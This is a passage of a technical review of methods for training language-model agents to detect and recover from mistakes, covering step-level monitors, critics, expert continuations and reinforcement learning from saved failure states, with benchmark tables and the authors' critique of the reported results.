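Most of the tests above use only failed runs, so every run contains a mistake and the detector only has to choose the step. Rahman and colleagues included runs without mistakes, but their models could still read each whole run before answering. A monitor that watches a run in progress has to decide at every step whether anything is wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will interrupt about 87% of flawless 100-step runs.

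The monitor also has to catch the error in time. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the first visible sign of it, and the point after which the agent can no longer recover. In the shipping example, the visible sign appears at step 4 and the run ends at step 5, which leaves one turn to act. A monitor could raise the alarm at step 2, but only by comparing the table's year with the year in the request.

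Reading a run in pieces doesn't in itself make the faulty step harder to find. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* found that models located the faulty step better when they read the log step by step than when they read it all at once, because they tend to lose details in long texts. A monitor is at a disadvantage because it has neither the later steps nor the information that the run fails.

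Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a monitor to find the faulty step, using a mixture of planted and natural errors. In the first stage of training, the monitor compares two versions of a run that differ by one turn. It should let the run continue in the version that stops just before the decisive error and raise an alarm in the version that includes it. The monitor is then trained with reinforcement learning. On the paper's own data, the 7-billion-parameter monitor identified the exact step in 59.5% of failing runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step in 54.0% of failing runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of sound ones.

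*AgentForesight* also reports 57.7% accuracy on Who&When, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages don't fit the same number of runs. The first matches 15 out of 26 and the second 16 out of 42, so each model's score probably covers only the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, the trained monitor may have found no more errors than GPT-4.1 but raised fewer incorrect alarms.

### Checking an action before it runs

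The critic in *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges each action before the agent carries it out. This matters in customer service, where a mistaken refund may be impossible to reverse. The method doesn't plant faults, so it has to get its labels another way:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts 500 retail tasks five times each, which gives 2,500 runs.
2. A team of language-model agents judges every action for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools, and explains each verdict. It can consult the correct sequence of actions where one is available.
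3. A small critic learns to reproduce the verdicts and explanations from only what the agent could see at that step.
4. The critic then checks actions during new runs, and an agent model trains on the runs that succeed.

Training makes the critic reject far fewer correct actions. From the shares that Saeidi and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 as critic rejected about 66% of correct actions, while the trained critics rejected 15% to 18%. Qwen3-32B's average success rate was 31.7% without a critic, 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as critic, and 30.4% with the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The trained critic didn't raise the average, but it made the agent more consistent. The agent completed the same task four times out of four in 19.5% of cases instead of 11.5%.

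The table shows the results for agents based on Qwen3-8B. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate in a single run, and the second is the rate of success in all four of four runs. All training used retail tasks.

| Agent | Retail (114 tasks) | Airline (50) | Telecom (18) | Telehealth (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.1 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.9 / 5.6 | 32.5 / 20.0 |
| Trained on successful runs only | 27.6 / 12.2 | 14.0 / 6.0 | 29.2 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
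| CAST agent | 30.0 / 14.8 | 9.5 / 6.0 | 30.6 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
| CAST agent with critic | 29.8 / 13.0 | 20.5 / 12.0 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 32.5 / 25.0 |

In retail, most of the improvement came from training on successful runs, and the critiques added less than 3 points. Keeping the critic at run time didn't help in retail. It helped on airline and telecom tasks and hurt on telehealth tasks. The telecom test has only 18 tasks, however, so the increase from 11.1% to 27.8% amounts to three tasks. Transfer was worse for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its single-run success on airline tasks fell from 32.5% before training to 19.0% after CAST training, or to 27.5% with the critic.

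When the trained critics gave Qwen3-32B feedback on a faulty action, it corrected the action in 82% to 88% of cases. In Hu and colleagues' takeover tests, agents failed in about 63% of attempts even when they knew where the error was. The tasks and models differ, but recovery is also easier when the warning comes before the agent acts, because the agent only has to choose another action and has no damage to undo.

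## Expert continuations from the learner's own mistakes

Researchers can let a learner make its own mistakes instead of guessing which ones it will make. The learner, or student, starts a task, and a stronger model, the teacher or expert, takes over partway through in the same environment, with the files, programs and history the student left. The teacher's actions from that point form the expert continuation. Training masks the student's turns, so the student learns to reproduce only the teacher's actions.

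*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld in which an agent had to find the longest-lived and shortest-lived animals, which were outdoors. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, spent ten turns repeating commands to go outside, open "outside" and look around, but never tried to open the door. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, then took over, opened the door on its first turn and finished the task four turns later. The teacher's own demonstrations would probably never include this situation.

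The teacher sometimes has to repair damage too. In an example from *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the student had written incorrect output to a file before the teacher took over on turn 4. The teacher overwrote the file and finished in three turns.

### Switching at a random turn

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to agents that fix software. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, explains why DAgger's step-by-step advice is awkward for language agents. One step of advice doesn't produce a finished run that can be tested, and the expert has to process the whole history again at every step. If the expert instead takes over and finishes the task, it processes the student's history only once and produces a result that can be tested.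 However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies, because the situations after the switch result from the expert's actions instead of the student's.

The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a switching turn at random, between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a solution sooner, discard the run.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's usual format and let the expert continue. Nothing tells it that another model took the earlier turns.
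4. Run the project's unit tests, and discard the run if any of them fail.
5. Discard the run if it repeats an identical action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row.
6. Train the student on the expert's turns only.

In one run, the student had to fix YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files, so that it would accept a list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns reading the same few source files in pieces, over and over. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took over, read two more pieces, and found that the code expected a single block of text instead of a list. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug, fixed the code and ran the project's tests.

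Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from the expert. They used two students that had already learned from Claude's demonstrations, and recorded 50 runs per model on 10 software problems. At each turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then fitted a normal distribution to each model's vectors and calculated the Fréchet distance between student and expert:

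d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two distributions, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe their spread, and the distance is zero if the distributions match. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Separate samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together, so the growth doesn't just reflect runs spreading out over time. But a mistake and a different approach that works equally well can both increase the distance.

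### What the continuations added

The main student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Lauffer and colleagues had first trained on 2,000 of Claude's demonstrations. The table shows how many tasks it completed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

| Further training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 ordinary demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 continuations and 961 ordinary demonstrations | 39.0% |
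| 961 continuations and 2,000 ordinary demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Same, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The best mixture raised the score by 8.8 points, but about the same number of ordinary demonstrations raised it by 4.8. The continuations therefore seem to add about 4 points, or 20 tasks. Claude wrote both kinds of data, so the difference doesn't come from a better teacher. In early experiments, the mixture also worked better than either kind of data alone.

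Comparisons with other work are less clear. SWE-smith, which released the ordinary demonstrations, reports 40.2% for a 32B model trained on about 5,000 of them, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for the same model in their own set-up.

Without masking, the 32B student scored lower than it did with ordinary demonstrations alone, even though every training run had passed its tests. Training the student entirely on its own successful runs also made it much worse. A successful run can still contain many bad habits, and training on the whole run reinforces them. A 7B student, however, did equally well with or without masking. It completed 17% of tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of issues, in both cases, compared with 13.3% before the extra training.

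In the 32B experiment, only 3.6% of the runs were repetitive, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. In the 7B experiment, 8.5% were repetitive, and leaving them in reduced the score to 11%, below the student's starting score. Masking already removes the student's loops from the training targets, so the harm probably comes from the expert's turns. An expert can continue the student's pattern, as Claude did in the YamlLint run when it began by reading the next two pieces of the same file. The filter should have removed that run, which has more than 20 file views in a row, so the researchers may have applied the rule differently from how they describe it.

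Lauffer and colleagues tested whether the timing of the switch matters by training on three sets of 372 continuations, each with 372 ordinary demonstrations added. Switching at turns 0–6 gave 31.0%, turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. They conclude that later switching helps more, but the largest gap is only 8 tasks out of 500. All three scores are close to the student's starting score of 31.2%, so there was little improvement to compare.

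None of these figures is a recovery rate. The switch to the expert comes at a random point, so the student may not have made a mistake by then, and the expert may just be continuing good work. Among failed runs that never submitted a solution, 58.0% were stuck in a loop before training, 50.0% after training on ordinary demonstrations and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. These percentages are no evidence that the continuations taught the student to escape from loops.

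### Teacher and student taking turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. They let the teacher and student alternate within a run, but the teacher proposes an action at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student is trained to reproduce those proposals. If the student opens the wrong file, the environment shows that file, and the teacher's next proposal has to take it into account.

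Training takes five rounds, with runs on 512 tasks in each. In round i, the probability that the teacher acts on any given turn is

βᵢ = max(0.6, 1 − 0.2(i − 1))

In the first round the teacher takes every turn, so the data are ordinary demonstrations. The teacher's share falls to 80% in the second round and to 60% in the third, where it stays. Even then, the student has about a 1% chance of taking any particular five turns in a row (0.4⁵). Its mistakes rarely compound for long, so most of the recoveries it learns start at a low error depth.

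In a second version, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finishes the task, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. Unlike in that method, the student also trains on what the teacher would have done during those early turns.

The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks completed, excluding 34 that didn't run in the researchers' set-up. In on-policy distillation, the student works alone and the teacher scores each of the student's tokens by the probability the teacher would have given it.

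| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Mixing student and teacher turns beat ordinary demonstrations by 4.4 and 6.4 points. It also beat a single switch from student to teacher by about 2.5 points, possibly because mixing spreads the student's actions over the whole run. After a single switch, the teacher creates every later situation.

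The comparison with ordinary demonstrations isn't quite even, because the demonstrations had to pass the tests, which left 684 runs, while the mixed runs only had to end in a valid submission. But more training on the demonstrations doesn't seem to close the gap. On a sample of 100 tasks, the score from demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while mixing turns reached 26%. The GRPO result is harder to interpret because that model trained on only 293 tasks.

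Li and colleagues also tracked covariate shift during training. They let the 4B student run alone and measured how much its token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached, using a quantity called reverse KL divergence:

D = average of [log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)]

When the student trained only on ordinary demonstrations, D fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then climbed back to 0.126 as training continued. The rise means the student was drifting away from the teacher in the situations where it had to act by itself. In both kinds of mixed run, D stayed near 0.10. Neither this study nor the one by Lauffer and colleagues reports a recovery rate.

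### Choosing where to take over

A random switch may produce a continuation of a run that was going well. In *PivotOPD* (2026), the teacher instead reads the finished run and its outcome, picks turns where the student may have gone wrong, and names the actions that would recover from there. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld runs, at least one pick was within one turn of the true mistake, at least twice the rate for random picks.

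RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), the training method in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, also searches for new mistakes. It stores all the runs for a desktop task as a tree, in which each node is a screenshot and each branch is an action. The system can return to any node by replaying the actions that led there. It builds the tree as follows:

1. An agent attempts the task four times, and a judge model marks each attempt as a success or failure.
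2. The system picks a fragile state on a successful run, where the agent is likely to choose a wrong action. It replays the run to that point and lets the agent continue, which may reveal a new way to fail.
3. A model called the reflector compares a failed run with neighbouring branches, finds where it went wrong and writes advice. The system restores that state, and a recovery model continues with the advice.
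4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds, for a total of 68 runs per task.

The fragility score of state i is

fᵢ = (1 − rᵢ) + c√(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (Vᵢ + 1))

The agent proposes several next actions, and rᵢ is the share that a critic model judges correct. If the critic approves one in four, 1 − rᵢ is 0.75. Vᵢ and Vₚ count how often the system has branched from this state and from the one before it, and c is a constant set to 0.25. The second term steers the search towards states it has branched from less often.

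In one tree, the agent had finished changing a computer's language settings but then also removed English. The reflector advised restoring English because the task hadn't asked for its removal, and the recovery model added it back. When Bu and colleagues tested the help separately on GUI-RobustEval, the recovery model succeeded in 42.9% of cases without help and 46.1% with both the location and the advice, so most of its successes didn't depend on help.

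RoTS trains on individual steps instead of whole runs. Critic models remove incorrect steps from both successful and failed runs, and the student learns only from the rest. Another model sorts the remaining steps into ordinary steps and reflection steps, in which the agent explicitly acknowledges a mistake and says how it will fix it. The full dataset has 720,000 ordinary steps and 80,000 reflection steps.

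The mistakes in this dataset are natural, but they come from OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus rather than from the students, which are two Qwen2.5-VL models. Qwen3-VL-Plus is also the recovery model.

### Human slips, agent errors and the right amount of reflection

Human demonstrations also contain reflection steps, because people make mistakes and correct them. Bu and colleagues compared these with reflections on agents' errors by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four datasets of 100,000 steps each. Reflection steps made up 10% of each dataset that contained them. "Recovery" is the success rate in GUI-RobustEval when the model takes over after an error. The last two columns show the average success rate on OSWorld and the share of tasks completed in all four runs.

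| Ordinary steps | Reflection steps | Recovery | OSWorld | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human | Human | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Human | RoTS | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| RoTS | RoTS | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing 10,000 human reflections with 10,000 from RoTS raised recovery by 8 points and OSWorld success by 2.7 points. This is some of the best evidence that the source of the errors matters, because the amount of data stayed the same. Human slips tend to be small and immediately visible, such as a misplaced click, while agents often choose a wrong plan and take several steps before the problem shows.

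However, the recovery test may favour RoTS, because some errors in GUI-RobustEval come from the OpenCUA and UI-TARS model families, which also produced many of the training errors. The OSWorld tasks start from a clean state, so the smaller gain there is a fairer estimate of the practical benefit. The reflections also differ in the source of their reasoning, since Qwen3-VL-Plus rewrote the thoughts in the RoTS data.

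More reflection isn't always better. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* also reports what happened when reflection steps replaced different shares of the 100,000 RoTS steps:

| Share of reflection steps | OSWorld | All four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 7.8% |

At 30%, the model did worse than with no reflection steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that too many examples teach the model to reflect when it has nothing to fix. The full-scale model did this on a shopping site when it mistook a page that hadn't finished loading for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was. The exact benefit of reflection is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper puts the score without reflection steps at 18.5% instead of 17.1%, but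 the model did better than either score at 10% and worse than both at 30%.

Most of the benefit came from short recoveries. Without reflection data, the model recovered from 12.1% of errors in GUI-RobustEval. Adding only recoveries of at most two steps raised this to 15.5%, allowing up to five steps raised it to 20.7%, and allowing any length raised it to 22.1%. The total amount of data was the same each time. This supports using short episodes, at least for desktop tasks that agents attempt within 50 steps.

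Both ways of growing the tree raised the recovery rate. With a similar budget, independent runs from the start gave a rate of 12.1%. Branching from fragile states gave 14.4%, recovering from located errors gave 18.1%, and doing both gave 22.1%.

### Repairing a finished failure

Xie and colleagues let the student finish before the teacher takes over. To build their dataset, ReTerm-10K, they had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each command-line task several times. They saved a snapshot of the machine before running the tests, so the tests couldn't alter it, and kept the snapshots of failed attempts.

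DeepSeek-V4-Pro then continued from each snapshot. It knew that the attempt had failed but saw no test results, so it had to find the problem from the history and the machine. Its instructions set out a procedure:

- Inspect what the failed attempt left behind, including temporary files and running processes.
- Work out again what the original task requires.
- Diagnose the failure, using a new test instead of the ones the student wrote.
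- Decide what to keep, repair, isolate or throw away.

The independent test is there because a student that misunderstands the task often writes tests with the same mistake. If the independent test fails, the teacher should rethink the approach instead of patching it again.

Four filters removed continuations that failed the task's tests, contained malformed messages or tool calls, broke the task's explicit constraints, or repeated a failing action without changing anything. Fixed rules handled the first two checks. For the other two, rules flagged suspicious runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged them in context. It ignored violations by the student and didn't count rerunning a test after a new repair as pointless repetition.

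About 10,000 continuations remained, most commonly 9 to 16 turns long. Xie and colleagues used 6,000 for supervised fine-tuning and kept the tasks from the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They removed the detailed procedure from the training examples and left only the short notice of failure, so the student had to learn the procedure from the teacher's behaviour.

Fine-tuning alone raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. Those tasks start from a clean state and give no failure notice, so the training helped in situations unlike the one it used. But the paper doesn't compare this training with the same number of ordinary teacher demonstrations, which might have produced a similar gain. That comparison matters because ordinary demonstrations accounted for about half of the improvement in Lauffer and colleagues' results.

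If the teacher takes over only at the end, the student also gets no practice at interrupting a run that is going wrong. Taking over in the middle can provide that practice, but only if the student has already made a mistake and the teacher notices it.

### Dependence on the teacher

An expert continuation can teach a recovery only if the expert can perform it. To test how serious this limit is, *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) took the turns where an untrained student's choices differed most from its teacher's and had the teacher take over eight times from each. In every environment, the teacher finished more often than the student had from the same states. This suggests that the teacher can still recover from many situations where the student fails.

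Even a strong teacher can struggle to continue from a student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a teacher could rescue a student's faulty solutions, which it calls recoverability. Late in those solutions, recoverability was only 0.14. In the paper's method, the teacher explains the errors in a critique instead of taking over, and the student uses the critique to rewrite the rest of its solution. The student therefore writes every token it trains on. When the teacher continued from the rewritten version with the critique in view, recoverability was 0.67.

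The best problem-solver may not be the best at recovering from someone else's mistakes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a teacher's accuracy at solving problems from scratch by 3.8 points, to 61.6%, but the teacher's ability to continue a student's work didn't improve as much. A teacher trained on students' partial solutions was better at continuing them but worse at solving problems from scratch. Letta found a similar mismatch when it gave agents another model's failed runs.

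Filtering makes the limit less visible. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, the student and expert together solved 62.3% of the main set of training problems but only 12% of a harder set. Filtering with tests removed every failed rescue, so the final dataset contained few examples of recovery on hard problems. Relaxing the filter isn't an easy solution, because that would let bad repairs into the data.

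A student can still outperform its teacher. RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 35.2% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, the model that performed the recoveries. Searching and filtering help explain the difference. On average, 22.8% of runs in the RoTS trees succeeded, but 61.2% of tasks had at least one successful run, so the student trained on runs much better than the typical attempt. The teacher was still slightly ahead on GUI-RobustEval, where every case starts with an error.

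*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not need a stronger model. It builds a tree of the student's own runs, then has the student review each failed run and find the first step it can recognise as wrong. The student labels each action good, bad or uncertain, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). The method then joins the failed run, at the step the student identified, to a neighbouring successful branch and trains the student on the result.

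Agent-R beat other methods by 5.59% across three interactive environments. Its weakness is that the successful branch split off before the mistake, so its actions never had to deal with the mistake's effects. The runs that Kruengkrai and Yoshino merged have the same problem. The student also can't learn from errors it doesn't recognise, although repeating the process with the improved student may reveal more of them.

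In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a teacher checks each of the student's actions as it happens. When an action is wrong, the teacher writes a reflection and the corrected action in the first person, as if the student had caught the error itself.

### Data that goes stale

As fine-tuning changes a student, the turns collected from it earlier become less representative of the mistakes it now makes. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting new continuations over several rounds. Kumar and colleagues observed harm from this mismatch directly in their self-correction experiments.

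Li and colleagues collect new runs in each of their five rounds, so their student always trains on fairly recent behaviour. They didn't test the same method with runs from a fixed student, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using recent runs.

The RoTS results suggest that the errors in the training data don't have to match the student's own exactly. The students in that work improved by studying other agents' errors, which were presumably closer to their own than human errors were. Slightly old data may therefore still be useful, especially for common mistakes that persist through training. The risk of a mismatch grows if training continues long enough for new mistakes to replace those. Xie and colleagues expect this during reinforcement learning, so they use their fixed dataset only to prepare the student, then have it practise on its more recent failures.

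## Reinforcement learning from saved failure states

After learning from an expert's continuations, a student model can practise without the expert by restarting from saved failure states. It learns from its own attempts that pass the verifier, so it can learn repairs the expert never demonstrated.

Training can restart from a state saved before the mistake or after it. For the agent whose first QEMU launch left a stopped process holding port 2222, restarting before that launch lets the model practise launching QEMU correctly. If training restarts after the launch, the process is still there, and the model practises finding and removing it. Both can make long tasks more reliable. In the earlier per-step calculation, the first kind of practice lowers the error rate p, and the second raises the repair probability r.

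### Why restarts help GRPO

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose a model completes a hard task in 2% of its attempts. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

so about 72% of groups give no training signal. If the model succeeds in 30% of attempts from a saved state, a group almost certainly contains both successes and failures.

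Restarting from a saved state can also shorten each attempt. If the task takes 40 turns and the state was saved at turn 30, each attempt needs only 10 new turns.

| | From the start | From turn 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 30% |
| Turns for 16 attempts | 640 | 160 |
| Chance of mixed results in the group | 28% | 99.7% |
| Average turns per group with mixed results | about 2,300 | about 160 |

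Reaching the saved state takes another 30 turns if no earlier run has reached it. Even with those included, restarting takes about one-twelfth as many turns in this example.

The benefit depends on the choice of state. The 30% success rate is an assumption, and a badly damaged state could have a rate near zero. A state can also be too easy, because a group of attempts with a 98% success rate is as likely to have uniform results as one with a 2% success rate. Attempts that start from turn 30 don't train the model on the first 30 turns, so the model needs ordinary attempts as well.

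### Practising repair in the damaged state

Xie and colleagues keep the damage. Their reinforcement learning method, ReTerm-GRPO, starts from the model they fine-tuned on teacher recoveries and trains it on ordinary attempts and recoveries together. Each update works like this:

1. The model attempts 8 tasks from a clean state, 16 times each.
2. It attempts 2 recovery tasks from a queue, also 16 times each. Every attempt starts with a restored copy of the machine, the history of the failed run and a short recovery prompt.
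3. The tests score all 160 attempts, and GRPO updates the model.
4. For each ordinary task with at least one failure, the system picks a failed attempt and saves it as a new recovery task at the front of the queue.

Along with the notice of failure, the prompt includes instructions to repair incorrect changes and preserve useful progress.

The training objective is the average over all ten groups:

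J = (J₁ + … + J₈ + J′₁ + J′₂) / 10

where each J is the GRPO objective for an ordinary group and each J′ is the objective for a recovery group. Recovery therefore makes up a fifth of the objective.

The queue keeps the failures recent, which a fixed dataset can't do. Each update can add up to eight recovery tasks to the queue but uses only two, starting with the newest. As long as the model fails often, it mostly trains on mistakes from the last few updates. If an update produces few failures, the queue supplies slightly older ones. When the queue is full, the oldest tasks drop out.

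ReTerm-GRPO restarts from the end of a failed attempt, and a recovery can take up to 32 turns, the same limit as an ordinary attempt. It therefore doesn't save turns the way the example above does, so any advantage has to come from what the model learns in the damaged state.

The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher recoveries | 25.8% |
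| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then ReTerm-GRPO | 34.8% |

Xie and colleagues don't state whether standard GRPO started from the fine-tuned model or the original one, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the restarts. If it started from the fine-tuned model, it added 2.2 points, compared with 9.0 for ReTerm-GRPO. If it started from the original model, it added 7.8 points, and most of the difference between the final scores could come from the fine-tuning. They describe the baseline as standard GRPO in place of ReTerm-GRPO, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that both methods started from the same model. They also don't state whether both used the same amount of computation.

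The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 6.8-point lead over standard GRPO is about six tasks. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs.

Xie and colleagues also measured recovery more directly. They used a judge model to identify errors in each agent's Terminal-Bench runs and classify whether the agent had fixed them, and people then checked its verdicts. A fixed error counted as a recovery even if the task later failed for another reason. The judge model looked for five types of error: poor planning, misuse of commands, faulty code or files, inadequate checking, and poor management of time and other resources. ReTerm-GRPO had a higher recovery rate than standard GRPO for all five, but its rate was at most 32% for every type except misuse of commands. These runs started from a clean state with no failure notice, so the agent had to notice its errors without being told.

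One example shows how the trained models differed in checking their work. The task was to write a web page that would trigger an alert in the browser even after a filter had removed dangerous code. In an earlier attempt, the agent had written a link that did nothing until someone clicked it. A test script then exited without printing anything, and the agent took this as proof that the page worked. Starting from this state, the model trained with standard GRPO also took the script's exit as proof and submitted the page at once. The ReTerm-GRPO model eventually reasoned that the script might not be running any tests. It loaded the page in a browser, saw no alert, and resumed work on the page. This is one of five examples that Xie and colleagues chose, and ReTerm-GRPO recovered in all five, so they don't measure how much the models differ overall.

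### Practising on simulated error messages

Saving and restoring virtual machines requires a lot of infrastructure. Fission-GRPO, the method in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, needs none of it because the saved state is only text. It targets a common failure in small models. In one case, an agent tried to cancel a flight and got an error because the passenger had already checked in. The agent then invented an option to force the cancellation, and kept sending the same call after the tool rejected it.

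The training set has 630 examples. Each contains a conversation up to a single decision, along with the correct next tool call. The method works as follows:

1. The model makes 8 attempts at the next call, and ordinary GRPO updates it.
2. A program compares each call with the correct one. If a call has the wrong format, the program returns a standard message. If the format is right but the content is wrong, a second model writes a realistic error message.
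3. The conversation, the wrong call and the error message go into a store of recent failures.
4. The model takes the newest failures from the store and makes several new attempts at each. GRPO then updates it again, comparing only attempts that follow the same failure.

The model that writes the messages, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, is given both the wrong call and the correct one. This lets it explain an error without running any tool, but its message may also reveal the correct call. Two people judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not reveal it. Still, one message the paper gives as an acceptable example tells the agent that the status parameter "expects value OPEN", which is very close to the answer.

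The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3 models completed on three benchmarks. BFCL tests function calls over several turns, and TAU-Bench and TAU2-Bench simulate customer service.

| Size and training | BFCL | TAU retail | TAU airline | TAU2 retail | TAU2 airline | TAU2 telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none | 7.8 | 6.1 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 17.1 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 32.5 |
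| 1.7B, Fission-GRPO | 20.4 | 7.8 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| 4B, none | 19.4 | 19.1 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 36.4 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| 4B, Fission-GRPO | 40.9 | 37.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 42.5 |
| 8B, none | 28.8 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 42.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| 8B, Fission-GRPO | 46.8 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 55.0 |

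Fission-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO in every column, but its lead over improved versions of GRPO was smaller. One of these, Dr.GRPO, scored 44.9% on BFCL with the 8B model and beat Fission-GRPO on TAU2 retail (39.5%) and TAU2 airline (34.0%). Some test sets are also small. The TAU airline set has 50 tasks, so the 4-point lead there amounts to two tasks.

On BFCL, the 8B model's recovery rate was 5.7 points higher on average than with ordinary GRPO, and its error-free success rate was 1.75 points higher. The largest gain in recovery, 11.8 points, came in conversations with long contexts. This is encouraging for short episodes, since the model practised one decision at a time in training but was tested over several turns. There is still room for improvement. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* reports that Qwen3-8B recovered in 17% to 23% of runs with an error, depending on the type of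 task, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in 40% to 57%.

Most of the benefit came from the error messages. The researchers tested a version where the model got the same generic message after every error, with instructions to check its format, function name and parameters.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.12% | 36.38% | 42.75% |
| Retries after a generic message | 17.75% | 37.25% | 44.00% |
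| Retries after a specific message | 20.38% | 40.87% | 46.75% |

Retrying after a generic message accounts for between a fifth and a third of the gain on BFCL. The rest depends on messages written by a model that knows the right answer. Real tools may return less helpful messages, so it would be useful to know how the trained models behave after vague errors.

Extra training doesn't explain the gain. Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and ordinary GRPO 41.75% after 432 updates each. After 312 updates each, they scored 46.12% and 43.75%. The updates were also equal in size, but the comparison doesn't count the computation needed to write the error messages.

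### Going back to the turn before the mistake

*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PivoARL, a method that trains a model to choose the right action instead of repairing the wrong one. The model reads its failed attempt, identifies the earliest wrong turn and writes a short remark on what to do differently. The environment returns to the state before that turn, and the model continues from there with the remark in its prompt. The model gets up to three attempts in total.

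A successful retry creates a problem for assigning credit. The turns before the mistake helped to produce the success, but the mistake and the turns after it did not. If the model made its mistake at turn k, PivoARL gives turn t the return

Gₜ = gₜ + 0.6 G′ for t < k

Gₜ = gₜ for t ≥ k

where gₜ is the reward that the failed attempt itself earned from turn t onwards, with later rewards discounted, and G′ is the return of the retry. The correct early turns therefore share in the later success, while the mistake gets nothing from it. The model also earns a reward for its review of the failed attempt if the retry succeeds.

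Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four simulated environments. Each cell below gives the success rate on the first attempt, then the share of tasks completed within three attempts. PivoARL builds on GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. With MetaRL, the agent also reviews its failures but always retries from the start.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Minesweeper | ScienceWorld |
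|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 85.9 / 89.8 | 67.9 / 82.6 | 42.2 / 48.4 | 78.9 / 89.8 |
| MetaRL | 82.0 / 86.7 | 63.2 / 75.2 | 39.8 / 61.5 | 94.5 / 98.4 |
| PivoARL | 89.8 / 94.5 | 66.7 / 83.8 | 48.4 / 78.1 | 98.4 / 100 |

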